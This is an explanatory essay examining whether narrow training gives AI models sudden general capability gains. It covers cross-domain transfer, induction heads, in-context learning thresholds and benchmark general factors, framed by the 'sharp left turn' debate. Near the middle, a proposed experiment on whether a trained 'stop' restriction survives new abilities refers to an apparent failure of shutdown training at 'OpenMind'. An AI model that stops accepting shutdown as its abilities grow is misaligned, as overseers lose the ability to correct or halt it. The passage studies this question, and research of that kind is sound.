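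The difficulty of the training problems also affects transfer. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained a model on maths problems of mixed difficulty, it scored 82.3 per cent on HumanEval, a fairly easy programming test. When they trained it on mostly hard problems, it scored 73.1 per cent but did better at competition maths. Tan and colleagues used the harder selection, which may be one reason they saw no transfer to HumanEval.

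Cheng, Huang and colleagues also propose a reason why the same practice can help one domain and harm another. They divide solving a problem into choosing a strategy and carrying it out. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that reinforcement learning keeps the strategies that worked in training, in their original proportions, and suppresses the rest. Supervised fine-tuning keeps only the strategies in the demonstrations, which would explain why it does more damage.

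Suppose a model faces planning problems it has never trained on. It works through the cases one by one on 20 per cent of the problems, and solves half of those. On the rest it guesses from a pattern, and solves 5 per cent. Its score is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05, or 14 per cent. If maths training makes it work through the cases on 80 per cent of the problems, without making it any better at either method, its score rises to 41 per cent. The same change would cut its score from 40 to 10 per cent in a domain where guessing works half the time and working through cases never does.

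So a threefold gain in an untrained domain could come from a change in which strategies a system tends to use. But the model in the proof has a fixed list of strategies, so it can't represent a system that invents a new one. The proof shows that transfer is possible without new abilities, but not whether real transfer happens that way.

*Not All Reasoning Generalizes* (2026) supports the same division with two models trained on artificial tasks. On maths tests, one was better at long mechanical calculation and the other at finding approaches to harder problems. The paper concludes that a preference for reasoning about a problem's structure carries over to maths, but carrying out the steps still requires training on maths.

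Training a model to use a tool in one domain can improve its performance in others. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights to solve maths problems by writing and running short programs. When they gave the tool to a 7-billion-weight model without this training, its score on WebInstruct, a broad set of questions, fell from 60.4 to 52.3 per cent. The model that had practised with the tool on maths scored 73.6 per cent, and the benefit extended to physics, business, philosophy and biology. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model had learnt how to use a tool, rather than anything about those subjects. Soares argues that many tasks teach the same lessons about thinking usefully, and learning when to run a program is a modest example.

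Some gains may not even be changes of that kind. GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. In the experiment by Yang, Wang and colleagues, the model began at 8 to 11 per cent, which suggests that it often failed to give an answer the checker could read. It scored 19.6 per cent after training on maths and 21.5 per cent after training on logic. Both scores are much higher than where the model began but still worse than guessing, so they are no evidence that it got better at science.

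### Sampling the untrained model many times

A common way to tell learning from elicitation is to let the untrained model try each problem many times. If it solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in N attempts is

pass@N = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose an untrained model has a 5 per cent chance of solving each problem in a test. After training, it has a 90 per cent chance on 70 per cent of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 63 per cent of the test on average, and the untrained model solves 5 per cent. With 64 attempts per problem, the untrained model solves about 96 per cent and the trained model about 70 per cent. Training has made the model more reliable on most of the test without enabling it to solve any problem that it couldn't solve before.

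According to Cheng, Hao and colleagues, Yue and colleagues observed this crossover in real models and concluded that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing reasoning easier to sample. In Cheng, Hao and colleagues' own tests, the 7-billion-weight model trained on GURU beat the original model on competition maths up to about 64 attempts per problem, then fell behind. The 32-billion-weight model stayed ahead of its original throughout. Both trained models also solved Zebra Puzzles that the originals missed even at the highest number of attempts tested. But GURU includes Zebra Puzzles, so this is evidence of learning in a trained domain, not of transfer.

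The best evidence that training can help a model solve new problems in a domain it wasn't trained on comes from Cheng, Huang and colleagues. They tested their maths-trained Qwen model on BoxNet, one of the tasks in Reasoning Gym. With one attempt per problem, the original model scored 3.8 per cent and the trained model 9.9 per cent. With 1,024 attempts, the score rose from 34 to 51 per cent, so the trained model solved some problems that the original had failed on every attempt. On most other tests, and especially in maths, the trained model did better than the original with one attempt but worse with 1,024.

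Even the BoxNet result doesn't prove that the model learnt a new method. If its chance of solving a problem rose from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 500, its chance of succeeding within 1,024 attempts would rise from 40 to 87 per cent. As with the zero score in DELTA, repeated failure doesn't rule out a small chance of success. Sampling settings also affect the results. Cheng, Hao and colleagues improved a trained model's results over many attempts by making its sampling more random. Counting any correct attempt as success is also useless for multiple-choice questions, because 16 random guesses at a four-option question will include the right answer 99 per cent of the time.

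Cheng, Huang and colleagues collected 16 solutions to each of 240 problems from the Qwen model before maths training and 16 more after it, then sorted them by approach. After training, the model used fewer approaches per problem, 2.66 on average instead of 3.24. But 12.7 per cent of its solutions took an approach that appeared in none of the original model's 16 solutions to the same problem. On one programming problem, the original always compared every pair of positions directly, while the trained model usually used binary search, which repeatedly halves the range to be searched. The original may already have been able to use binary search, which is a standard textbook method. An approach that it used 5 per cent of the time would be missing from 16 samples in 44 per cent of cases.

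Another control is to train a second copy with rewards that carry no information. Cheng, Hao and colleagues describe experiments in which random rewards, or rewards for wrong answers, considerably improved Qwen models' performance in maths, though these rewards helped other model families much less. If a copy trained on games with random rewards improved as much at algebra as a copy trained with real ones, the improvement couldn't come from learning which moves were good.

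An experimenter can control for answer format by first giving the untrained model practice at it, much as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did. Cheng, Hao and colleagues partly controlled for format. They used the same instructions for every copy, kept training until scores levelled off, and repeated the experiment on a larger model that was already better at following instructions. These steps make format less likely to explain the differences between their domains, but it could still explain some of the difference between the trained copies and the untrained model.

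### How far the gains reach, and how quickly they come

Several teams have found transfer, mainly to maths and to a lesser extent to code and science, where the models probably already had the most ability for training to draw out. Beyond these subjects, models seem to carry over a way of working, such as using a tool or choosing a more careful approach. Gains in logic and puzzles are much smaller, and other models sometimes get worse instead. As with DELTA, Pope would expect this pattern, and Yudkowsky could reply that even the largest of these models, with 72 billion weights, is too weak to have a general core.

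The held-out domains were also not very far from the trained ones. Almost all the tests consist of written questions with definite answers, even when the subject is medicine or philosophy. A model that answers more philosophy questions correctly after maths training has improved in another subject, but on the same kind of task. None of these experiments tested whether it could also run a project or win an argument.

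None of these studies reports a held-out domain in which a model's performance stayed level for most of training and then jumped. The curves that Tan and colleagues published for programming and science stay flat. Rewards in Reasoning Gym rose sharply at the start of training, but they were for the trained tasks, and part of the rise came from the bonus for correct formatting. The lack of reported jumps is weak evidence that they don't happen, because several teams, including Huan and colleagues, published mainly scores from before and after training, which don't show whether a gain was sudden or gradual.

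The closest thing to a sudden gain is in the maths scores that Yang, Wang and colleagues tracked at every step. These scores rose rapidly, without a long delay first, whichever domain the model was practising. When the model practised only on puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, its maths score rose by 24 points, but this fast gain in a held-out domain is not a good reason to think that the model had learnt any mathematics.

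## Can learning one thing unlock many domains at once?

Training in one domain may raise scores in another because the model already had much of the ability and lacked something else that the training supplied. If the lack of one thing holds back many abilities, a narrow change could improve them all. This possibility is the best reason to take a narrow jump seriously as evidence about the sharp left turn.

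### One missing skill

Krakovna and colleagues describe how such a change could be abrupt. A system improves steadily at many skills, but its progress in many domains depends on one skill it lacks. When it gains that skill, abilities it had already built up become much more effective. They call the unused ability a capability overhang. In one of their examples, the missing skill is situational awareness. The system comes to understand its place in the world, including how its developers train and deploy it, and can use this knowledge in its plans.

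Suppose an AI system works in six domains. To succeed at a task in any of them, it has to apply its knowledge of the domain and also keep its place in a long series of steps. If the two are independent, then

success rate = domain skill × shared skill

Training now raises the shared skill from 5 to 90 per cent and changes nothing else.

| Domain | Domain skill | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|
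| Algebra | 90% | 4.5% | 81% |
| Coding | 80% | 4% | 72% |
| Medicine | 70% | 3.5% | 63% |
| Contract law | 60% | 3% | 54% |
| Bookkeeping | 50% | 2.5% | 45% |
| Persuasion | 10% | 0.5% | 9% |

All six success rates rise 18-fold, although the system has learnt nothing new about algebra or law. If its domain skill in algebra had earlier climbed from 50 to 90 per cent, while the shared skill was still stuck at 5 per cent, its success rate in algebra would have risen only from 2.5 to 4.5 per cent, which developers could easily mistake for noise.

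The system is still bad at persuasion, because the shared skill can't supply the missing knowledge. Krakovna and colleagues suggest a different mechanism that could supply it. Training might find a general method of learning that replaces the system's separate rules of thumb for each domain and makes it learn much faster. In the example, this would improve the domain skills themselves, including persuasion.

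A bottleneck can also be trivial, as when a model knows the material but scores badly because it can't handle the format of a multiple-choice test. Losing track of a long plan is more serious because it limits what a system can do in the world. An experimenter could test for this bottleneck by supplying the missing skill from outside, for example with software that reminds the system where it is in the plan after every step. If losing track is the bottleneck, the system's success rates should rise to about the level its domain skills allow, without further training.

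### How an induction head works

In language models, the best-studied candidate for a skill that unlocks many domains is a small circuit that continues patterns. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues proposed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) that this circuit might be responsible for most in-context learning, which is a model's ability to use the text in its prompt without any change to its weights. In-context learning can help in many domains because it lets a model pick up a new task, such as translation or an invented code, from a few examples.

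The circuit consists of two attention heads. An attention head is a component of a transformer that, at each token, copies information from some of the earlier tokens. Suppose a model is processing the first page of *Harry Potter*. The name "The Dursleys", split into the tokens "The", "D", "urs" and "leys", has already appeared, and the model has now reached "urs" for the second time.

1. When the name first appeared, a head in an earlier layer recorded at "leys" that the token before it was "urs".
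2. At the second "urs", a head in a later layer, the *induction head*, searches for a position with that record and finds the first "leys".
3. The induction head copies "leys" and makes it more probable as the next token.

The circuit doesn't store particular pairs of tokens, so it works even on random sequences. It can also make some predictions worse. Once models developed induction heads, they became less accurate at predicting the first "Mrs Potter" in a text that had already mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice.

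Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, the largest with 13 billion weights. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a passage than the 50th. Early in training, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, this advantage rose abruptly from less than 0.15 nats (a logarithmic unit of prediction error) to about 0.4. Before the jump, the model typically gave the correct 500th token at most 1.16 times the probability it gave the correct 50th, and afterwards about 1.5 times. The advantage stayed nearly constant for the rest of training.

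Induction heads formed in the same window, and the change was large enough to leave a visible bump in the model's overall error. Only the one-layer models never went through this change, because an induction head has to use the output of another head in an earlier layer.

Olsson and colleagues rated their own evidence as follows. MLP layers are the parts of a transformer that process each token separately.

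| Models | Main evidence | That induction heads contribute | That they account for most in-context learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small, attention layers only | Removing heads | Strong, causal | Strong, causal |
| Small, with MLP layers | Removing heads | Strong, causal | Medium, causal |
| Large | Timing, and examples of what single heads do | Medium, correlational and mechanistic | Medium, correlational |

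In the small attention-only models, removing induction heads eliminated almost all in-context learning. The result is harder to interpret in models with MLP layers, where attention and MLP layers may produce the ability together. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from the large models. They also had only about 15 snapshots of each large model's training, so two changes could appear to coincide without being very close in time.

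They also changed when the circuit could form, by modifying the architecture so that a single layer could match a token by the one before it, with no help from an earlier layer. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and two-layer models developed it sooner than they had without the change. An experiment on training is valuable here because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) explains, removing a head from a finished model shows only that the model needs it, not that the ability developed because the head formed.

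Olsson and colleagues acknowledge another possible explanation, which is that the models learnt at this point to make one layer build on the output of another. This would allow many circuits to form, including induction heads, so the bottleneck would be more general than copying.

Some induction heads do more than copy. In the model with 13 billion weights, one head also linked matching words in English, French and German sentences. Another helped sort phrases such as "blue pear" and "June lion" into four categories, and directed about 65 per cent of its attention to earlier examples of the right category. These cases make it plausible that a single mechanism serves many tasks, but they are too few to show how much of a model's ability depends on it.

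### Copying is not the same as learning from examples

Later work has weakened the case that induction heads unlock learning in general. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) gave 12 language models, with 70 million to 7 billion weights, ten examples of a task and asked them to complete an eleventh. They compared induction heads with *function vector heads*, whose output represents the task the examples illustrate. If researchers shuffle the answers in a prompt, the examples no longer show what the task is, but inserting a function vector from an intact prompt helps the model answer correctly.

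Removing function vector heads greatly reduced accuracy. Removing induction heads also seemed harmful, mainly because some heads do both jobs. When Yin and Steinhardt kept the most important function vector heads, removing induction heads from models with more than a billion weights did about as little damage as removing random heads.

The two teams had measured different things. In most of the models, induction heads did matter more than function vector heads for the gap Olsson and colleagues had measured between the 50th and 500th tokens. They mattered much less for completing a task from examples. But in the smallest model, both kinds of head were about equally important for learning from examples, so an experimenter who studied only that model would have misjudged the larger ones.

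Yin and Steinhardt also found that many function vector heads began training as induction heads, while the reverse never happened. They speculate that the simpler induction mechanism helps the model learn the more complex one. If so, copying could still be a bottleneck, since a model that never learnt to copy would have trouble learning from examples.

Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, tested this by discouraging copying during training. They trained two models, each with a billion weights, on the same text. For one, they ignored the error on every token that the model could have predicted by repeating an earlier pair of tokens, which made up 31.7 per cent of the text. This model was 66 per cent less accurate than the other at repeating random sequences, and it never went through the sudden change in error.

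The copy-suppressed model still learnt from examples about as well as the ordinary model. Şahin and colleagues tested both on 34 tasks in which the model has to produce an answer instead of finding it in the prompt, such as "Cairo" for Egypt after "Greece: Athens" and "China: Beijing". The copy-suppressed model averaged 19.5 per cent and the ordinary model 20.6. On some tasks, however, an example can have the same answer as the question. When the researchers excluded such examples, the copy-suppressed model averaged 22.1 per cent and the ordinary model 15.1, and both began to improve at about the same point in training.

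Models can therefore learn from examples without the sudden jump in copying. They may still need a little copying, because the copy-suppressed model did develop some induction heads, though fewer and weaker ones. Neither model was good at the tasks, and the main comparison uses one training run of each, but a pair of models with 2.8 billion weights showed similar trends.

Induction heads still have a role. In *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) found that removing them impairs a model's recall of items in order more than removing random heads does. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) reports that removing the strongest induction head clearly reduced copying in three small models but had a weak or uncertain effect in the GPT-2 family. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more.

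Copying is useful in almost any domain, because novels, contracts and computer programs all contain repeated text. But a model that can copy a surname in a novel and a variable name in a program hasn't thereby become competent at literature and programming. Induction heads show that training can suddenly produce a widely useful operation, which is much less than the broad competence in Claim 1.

### From a list of tasks to a method of learning

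The general method of learning that Krakovna and colleagues describe has closer counterparts in some very small models. These models memorise their training tasks if there are only a few, but after training on enough different tasks, they learn new ones from examples in the prompt.

The contrast is clearest in Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*. Each task is a hidden set of eight numbers that work like prices. The model reads up to 16 examples in a row, each giving the quantities of eight goods and the total bill with a little random noise added, and has to predict the bill for a new basket. Unlike real prices and quantities, the numbers can be negative.

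One way to do this is to store the price lists from training. The best strategy of this kind averages the stored lists, giving each one a weight proportional to

exp(−E ÷ 2σ²)

where E is the list's total squared error on the examples so far and σ² is the variance of the noise, here 0.25. If one list has an error of 1 and another an error of 3, the first counts about 55 times as much. No strategy does better on the trained tasks, but this one does badly on a new task whose prices aren't close to any stored list.

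The alternative is a standard statistical method called ridge regression, which works out the prices directly from the examples. It finds the eight numbers that minimise

total squared error + σ² × sum of the squared prices

This is the best possible method for tasks drawn from the whole range, and it doesn't need a stored list.

Models trained on up to about 64 tasks behaved as if they were using a list of their training tasks. With more tasks, their performance moved smoothly towards ridge regression. A threshold appeared when Raventós and colleagues gave the models more training data without adding tasks. Models trained on up to 16,384 tasks then relied more on the list, while those trained on 32,768 or more moved closer to ridge regression, even though the list would have given a lower training error. The researchers infer that the transition would become perfectly sharp with unlimited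 data per task.

A smaller model crossed over between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, perhaps because it had less room to memorise. Weight decay also lowered the threshold. Each time the number of prices doubled, from 8 to 16 and then to 32, the number of training tasks needed only about doubled, although the range of possible tasks grows exponentially.

*Learning to grok* (He, Doshi and colleagues, 2024) examines what a learnt method consists of. Its tasks have the form z = ax + by modulo 29. The model sees values of x, y and z but never a and b, which define the task. Since a and b can each take 29 values, there are 841 tasks. A six-layer model trained on at least 256 of them could solve tasks it had never seen.

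Suppose a is 3 and b is 5. The prompt shows that (1, 2) gives 13 and (4, 1) gives 17. If the next input is (3, 6), which is three times (1, 2), the model can calculate 3 × 13 = 39, which is 10 modulo 29. This shortcut works only if the new input is a multiple of an earlier one. For (5, 3), the model has to add the two examples to get 13 + 17 = 30, which is 1 modulo 29. The model can solve both problems without working out a and b.

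He and colleagues identified three component skills: representing the numbers on circles (as networks that grok modular addition do), multiplying, and adding examples together. A two-layer model was good at the first two but poor at adding, so it relied on the shortcut. A four-layer model could do all three, and with about ten examples it solved unseen tasks almost perfectly.

This resembles the six-domain example because one weak component held back performance on hundreds of tasks. But He and colleagues compared two models of different depths, rather than watching a single model acquire the missing skill and then improve at everything.

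In *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022) ran the widest test of a learnt method. They made thousands of tasks from one collection of handwritten digits. For each task, they replaced every pixel with a random mixture of all the pixels and shuffled the labels, so that every picture of a 7 might carry the label 2. The model then had to learn from labelled examples which label went with which pattern.

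Models trained on few tasks recognised them immediately and gained nothing from the examples. Models trained on more tasks used the examples to identify which of those tasks they had been given. Those trained on at least 8,192 tasks could learn new ones. In another set of runs, the change began at about 6,000 tasks, and almost every run ended up either memorising or generalising.

Kirsch and colleagues also took a model trained only on digits and tested it on other kinds of picture. After 99 examples, it correctly classified 62 per cent of clothing images and 53 per cent of handwritten Japanese characters, where guessing would score 10 per cent. A simple classifier trained from scratch on the same examples by gradient descent, the standard method, reached 51 and 38 per cent. The digit-trained model scored only 19 per cent on colour photographs and 15 per cent on photographs of house numbers.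 Its accuracy on the colour photographs rose to about 45 per cent when a separate network that already recognised objects processed them first.

| Experiment | Training tasks needed | What changed there | What counted as a new task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirsch and colleagues | At least 8,192 (about 6,000 in another set of runs) | The model could learn unseen tasks from examples | New mixtures of pixels and labels, and new kinds of picture |
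| Raventós and colleagues | 16,384 to 32,768 (2,048 to 4,096 in a smaller model) | More training data favoured ridge regression over the stored list | A new set of eight hidden numbers |
| He and colleagues | 256 of 841 | The model could solve unseen tasks | A new pair of values for a and b |

### A threshold without a jump

The researchers trained a separate model for each number of tasks, so the steep rise on their graphs at each threshold is a difference between models. It doesn't mean that any one model improved suddenly.

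Progress within a single training run was sometimes gradual and sometimes sudden. Above the threshold, Raventós and colleagues' models kept moving closer to ridge regression throughout training. One of Kirsch and colleagues' models hardly improved for about 35,000 steps, and then its error dropped sharply. The researchers removed this delay by using the same arrangement of labels for part of every training batch, and the model then progressed smoothly from memorising to learning. The same kind of ability can therefore arrive suddenly or gradually depending on the mix of training data, which supports Krakovna and colleagues' decision to separate Claim 1 from Claim 1b.

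The ability can also disappear. When He and colleagues trained a six-layer model on 256 tasks, its accuracy on unseen tasks rose and then fell, probably because it came to rely on memorised solutions. A researcher who tested only the finished model would have concluded that it never learnt to generalise. *A Bayesian Perspective on the Role of Epistemic Uncertainty for Delayed Generalization* (2026) uses the same kind of arithmetic task to study how a model's uncertainty changes as it learns to generalise. The paper varies the number of tasks, prompt length and noise level, but doesn't test another kind of problem.

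### Are these miniature thresholds of generality?

In some ways, these experiments reproduce the structure of the sharp left turn better than a jump on one task does. Breadth is relative to what a system trained on, and a model that trained on 256 tasks and can learn the other 585 has moved beyond its training. A network that can only do addition has not. The cause of the change also fits the sharp left turn, because the model has replaced stored solutions with a method of learning. Chollet and Ruthenis both regard something like this as the mark of generality, though they disagree about whether it comes in degrees.

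Pope expects a model's range of abilities to grow with its training data, and these results partly support his view. Raventós and colleagues found that below the threshold, more data on the same tasks made a model worse at new ones, so it needed a greater variety of tasks. But above the threshold, training on a limited number of tasks was enough for the model to handle an unlimited number of new ones. Pope could reply that the training tasks covered the same range as the test tasks, so the model was only interpolating between tasks it had trained on.

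The main weakness is that all the tasks in each experiment belong to one family. He and colleagues count each pair (a, b) as a task, but someone else could count only one task, continuing a pattern of the form ax + by, which the model learnt to do with unfamiliar numbers. Counted that way, the number of new tasks falls from 585 to zero, although the model is the same. The regression experiment has the same problem. A spreadsheet can fit a line to any set of figures, but that ability doesn't make it generally intelligent.

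Kirsch and colleagues' result is harder to dismiss, because the training data didn't include clothes or Japanese characters. But their model can only sort inputs of a fixed size into a fixed number of classes, so it can't handle the regression or modular arithmetic problems, or write a contract. Kirsch and colleagues also point out that ordinary learning algorithms often process millions of examples, while theirs trained on sequences of 100.

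The thresholds are also hard to apply to language models. The model trained by He and colleagues learnt none of its tasks when batches were assembled randomly, so they had to choose training tasks in groups of four and include every task equally in each batch. Ordinary text isn't organised like this. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide text into tasks at all, so nobody can say whether a language model's training data contains more or fewer than 32,768 tasks.

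Like the network that only does addition, these small models have no goals that could fail to generalise. But in-context learning raises a safety problem in larger models, because a model's behaviour can change during use without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues note that this makes it harder to predict what a model will do after a long prompt. They also looked at whether in-context learning might involve an optimiser inside the model, which could pursue its own aims, and saw no evidence of one.

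A researcher could still use these models to test whether a restriction spreads as far as an ability. In He and colleagues' set-up, the researcher could train the model to output "stop" whenever x is 13, in every training task, and then check whether it still stopped in unseen tasks once it could solve them. A network that only adds has no new tasks in which to check this. If the model solved the new tasks but no longer stopped, the result would broadly resemble the failure of OpenMind's shutdown training. But the rule would only be a response to a symbol, so its failure would be weak evidence about whether a system that understood shutdown would go on accepting it.

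## Do capabilities rise together, and does that show a general gain?

If a single missing skill can hold back many abilities, those abilities should improve together once a system gains it. Claim 1a describes such an event, in which abilities in different domains generalise at the same time. Researchers have found plenty of evidence that language models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. But most of it comes from comparing finished models, whereas Claim 1a is about changes within a single system.

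### How to extract a general factor

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and in 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman proposed that a general factor explains this. Researchers now look for a similar factor in AI, with models in place of people and benchmarks in place of tests.

Suppose four models take three tests, with these scores in per cent:

| Model | Algebra | Law | Medicine |
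|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| B | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| C | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| D | 80 | 80 | 80 |

The researcher first puts the three tests on a common scale, so that each contributes one unit of variation, for a total of three, and then correlates each pair of tests. The average score on every test is 50, so the four models' algebra scores differ from the average by −30, −10, 10 and 30 points, and their law scores by −10, 10, −30 and 30. Multiplying each model's two deviations together and adding the products gives 300 − 100 − 300 + 900 = 800. Dividing by 2,000, the sum of the squared deviations on each test, gives a correlation of 0.4. The other two pairs have the same correlation.

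Finally, the researcher finds the weighted total of the three scores that captures the most variation between models. Since the correlations are all equal, each test gets the same weight. The total captures 1 + 0.4 + 0.4 = 1.8 of the three units of variation, or 60 per cent. Each test's correlation with this total, called its loading, is about 0.77.

This method is called principal component analysis. In a related method, factor analysis, researchers try to set aside variation specific to one test and take the variation the tests share as a sign of an underlying ability.

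The general factor in this table comes entirely from model D. The other three models all average 40 per cent, so they score the same on the factor, although A is the best of the three at medicine, B at law and C at algebra. Without D, every correlation falls from 0.4 to −0.5 and the general factor disappears.

### One factor or several

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analysed the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. A method that balances accuracy against simplicity selected three factors, which together accounted for 82 per cent of the variation. The researchers also correlated each factor with the logarithm of model size and with instruction tuning (extra training in following instructions).

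| Factor | Share of variation | Correlation with size | Correlation with instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehension | 33% | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| Language modelling (predicting the next token) | 31% | 0.49 | −0.50 |
| Reasoning | 17% | 0.51 | 0.44 |

Instruction-tuned models tended to be better at reasoning but worse at predicting text, a pattern that a single general factor can't represent. The correlation between reasoning and language modelling was only 0.22, too weak to distinguish from zero with 29 models. The three-factor model didn't fit the data very well, as one might expect with so few models, but a second statistical method grouped most of the tasks similarly.

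Ilić and Gignac (2024) analysed 591 models. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, they first tried to group the tests by the abilities that psychologists distinguish in people, but couldn't get an acceptable fit. They settled on two factors, one that combined reading and writing with specialist knowledge, and a general one that affected every test, which they called artificial general ability. The general factor explained 65.6 per cent of the variation, and the tests' average loading on it was 0.81.

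*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) applied principal component analysis to the test scores of models before instruction tuning. The first component was a weighted average of all the tests. The second gave more weight to mathematics and coding, and the third mainly reflected programming. Within a family of models, these components rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

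Two studies from 2026 report even stronger general factors. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* found that one factor accounted for 75 per cent of the variation among 156 models on ten benchmarks. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, the first component accounted for 90 per cent of the variation on five benchmarks. The same paper found a correlation of 0.04 between a programming test and a hard test of general knowledge, which would suggest that the two skills are almost unrelated. However, some of the paper's correlations may rest on as few as five models, and with five models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.87 to 0.89.

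These percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Burnell and colleagues included tests of plain text prediction, whereas the ten benchmarks in the 156-model study are all popular measures of a model's "intelligence". That study presents the high loadings partly as a warning that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Some of the overlap between benchmarks may be trivial, since practice with multiple-choice questions can raise scores in dozens of subjects at once.

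### Correlation between models is not transfer within one

Suppose model D were three separate programs sold under one name, each trained on a large amount of data about its own subject. The programs share nothing, so retraining the algebra program would not affect the law score. But the table would look the same, and the general factor would still account for 60 per cent of the variation.

Something similar could be true of real models. A developer who builds a larger model usually trains it on more of everything, including algebra, case law and medical text. All the scores then rise, whether or not learning algebra helped the model with law. So the straight lines in *Observational Scaling Laws* don't show whether more computing power strengthens one shared ability or many separate ones.

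Researchers can try to correct for model size. Ilić and Gignac found that the number of weights explained only about 25 per cent of the variation in their general factor. The remaining variation could reflect a shared ability, but it could also reflect differences in training, because a small recent model may have learnt from more and better text than a large old one.

Burnell and colleagues found almost no relationship between the amount of training text and any of their three factors. But they knew the amount for only 19 of the 29 models, and it ranged only from 180 billion to 400 billion tokens. They could easily have missed an effect in such a narrow range.

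The general-factor studies are only a weak test of the idea that skills share a core. Abilities mostly vary together, as Yudkowsky would expect, but Pope would expect the same of models with broad training data. The experiments that trained models on a single domain are a better test, and they found patchy gains.

### Abilities that arrive at different times

Another approach is to follow a single model through its training. Li, Fan and Zhou did this in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?* (2025) with OLMoE, a seven-billion-weight language model whose developers published saved versions from its pretraining. They chose ten versions at equal intervals and examined 10,000 training samples and 10,000 test questions in each of four domains: mathematics, code, common sense and specialist knowledge.

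Grokking experiments normally repeat the same training examples many times, but OLMoE was trained on most of its text only about once. Li and colleagues therefore counted a passage as memorised from the point when the model's error on it became small and stayed close to its final value. They also gave each saved version light instruction tuning before testing it, because a language model without this tuning may fail to give an answer it has learned.

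In each domain, test scores began to improve steadily only after the model had memorised a certain amount of text. That amount was much larger for mathematics and code than for common sense and specialist knowledge. Within mathematics, the later the model memorised a passage, the longer it then took to improve on related questions. Li and colleagues call this local grokking, and conclude that language-model pretraining doesn't produce the single synchronised jump seen in earlier small experiments.

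The differences in timing count against Claim 1a, at least for this model. It is less certain that the leaps were sudden, because Li and colleagues grouped the test questions by when the model began to answer them correctly every time. Suppose a test has 100 questions, and the model masters ten more at each of ten saved versions. Its overall score rises in a straight line. But if a researcher groups the ten questions mastered at the sixth version, the score for that group leaps at the sixth version because of how the researcher chose the questions.

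Ten snapshots are also too few to time changes precisely. Two abilities that emerged in the same tenth of training would appear to emerge together, even if one came well before the other. A brief event early in training, such as the formation of induction heads, could start and finish between snapshots.

Li and colleagues also looked for shared mechanisms inside the model. In OLMoE, a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small sub-networks, or experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. This let the researchers record each passage's route through the model. After the model had memorised a set of passages, their routes kept growing more alike, even though the error on them hardly changed. Li and colleagues interpret this as the model learning knowledge that applies to many passages.

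A common core would produce this kind of change, but so would learning a single subject, since two algebra problems call for similar work. Shared routes would be much better evidence of a core if they linked algebra with contract law and both subjects improved as the link formed.

### Many benchmarks in one number

Developers and forecasters often want a single measure of how capable a model is. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks progress in AI. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and colleagues, December 2025) describes the index's method, which is based on item response theory, a way of comparing people who took different tests.

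The method gives each model one number for its capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, s, which determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. The expected score is

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−s(C − D)))

For two imaginary benchmarks with a difficulty of 150, this gives the following scores.

| Model's capability | Gentle slope (s = 0.1) | Steep slope (s = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
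| 140 | 27% | 1% |
| 150 | 50% | 50% |
| 160 | 73% | 99% |

For the same 20-point gain in capability, the model goes from almost complete failure to almost complete success on the steep benchmark, while its score on the gentle one rises by less than half the scale. A computer adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Two models needn't have taken the same tests, as long as other models' scores link the tests they did take, so Epoch can compare a new model with one so old that no single benchmark is useful for both.

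The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet set at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. By Epoch AI's calculation, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. Models without this training have improved by about 6 points a year. The best score has risen in a straight line, as it would if a general ability grew steadily or if many separate skills jumped at different times.

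Epoch's general index can't be used to distinguish a narrow jump from a general gain, because its formula assumes that one number is enough to describe a model. If a model is much better at mathematics than its number predicts, the calculation treats the surplus as error. Epoch warns that a highly specialised model may get a low score despite being very capable in its own field, and it also publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. For example, a model with a mathematics index of 160 and a general index of 155 is as good at mathematics as expected of a model with a general index of 160, but weaker in other areas.

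A jump in one domain can easily be missed in an index that covers many. Suppose an index gives ten domains equal weight, and a new model gains 8 points in one and none in the others. The index rises by 0.8 points, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. The ECI isn't a simple average, but it leaves out many of the benchmarks in Epoch's cybersecurity index, so a jump in cybersecurity could barely show in it.

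### Claude Mythos Preview

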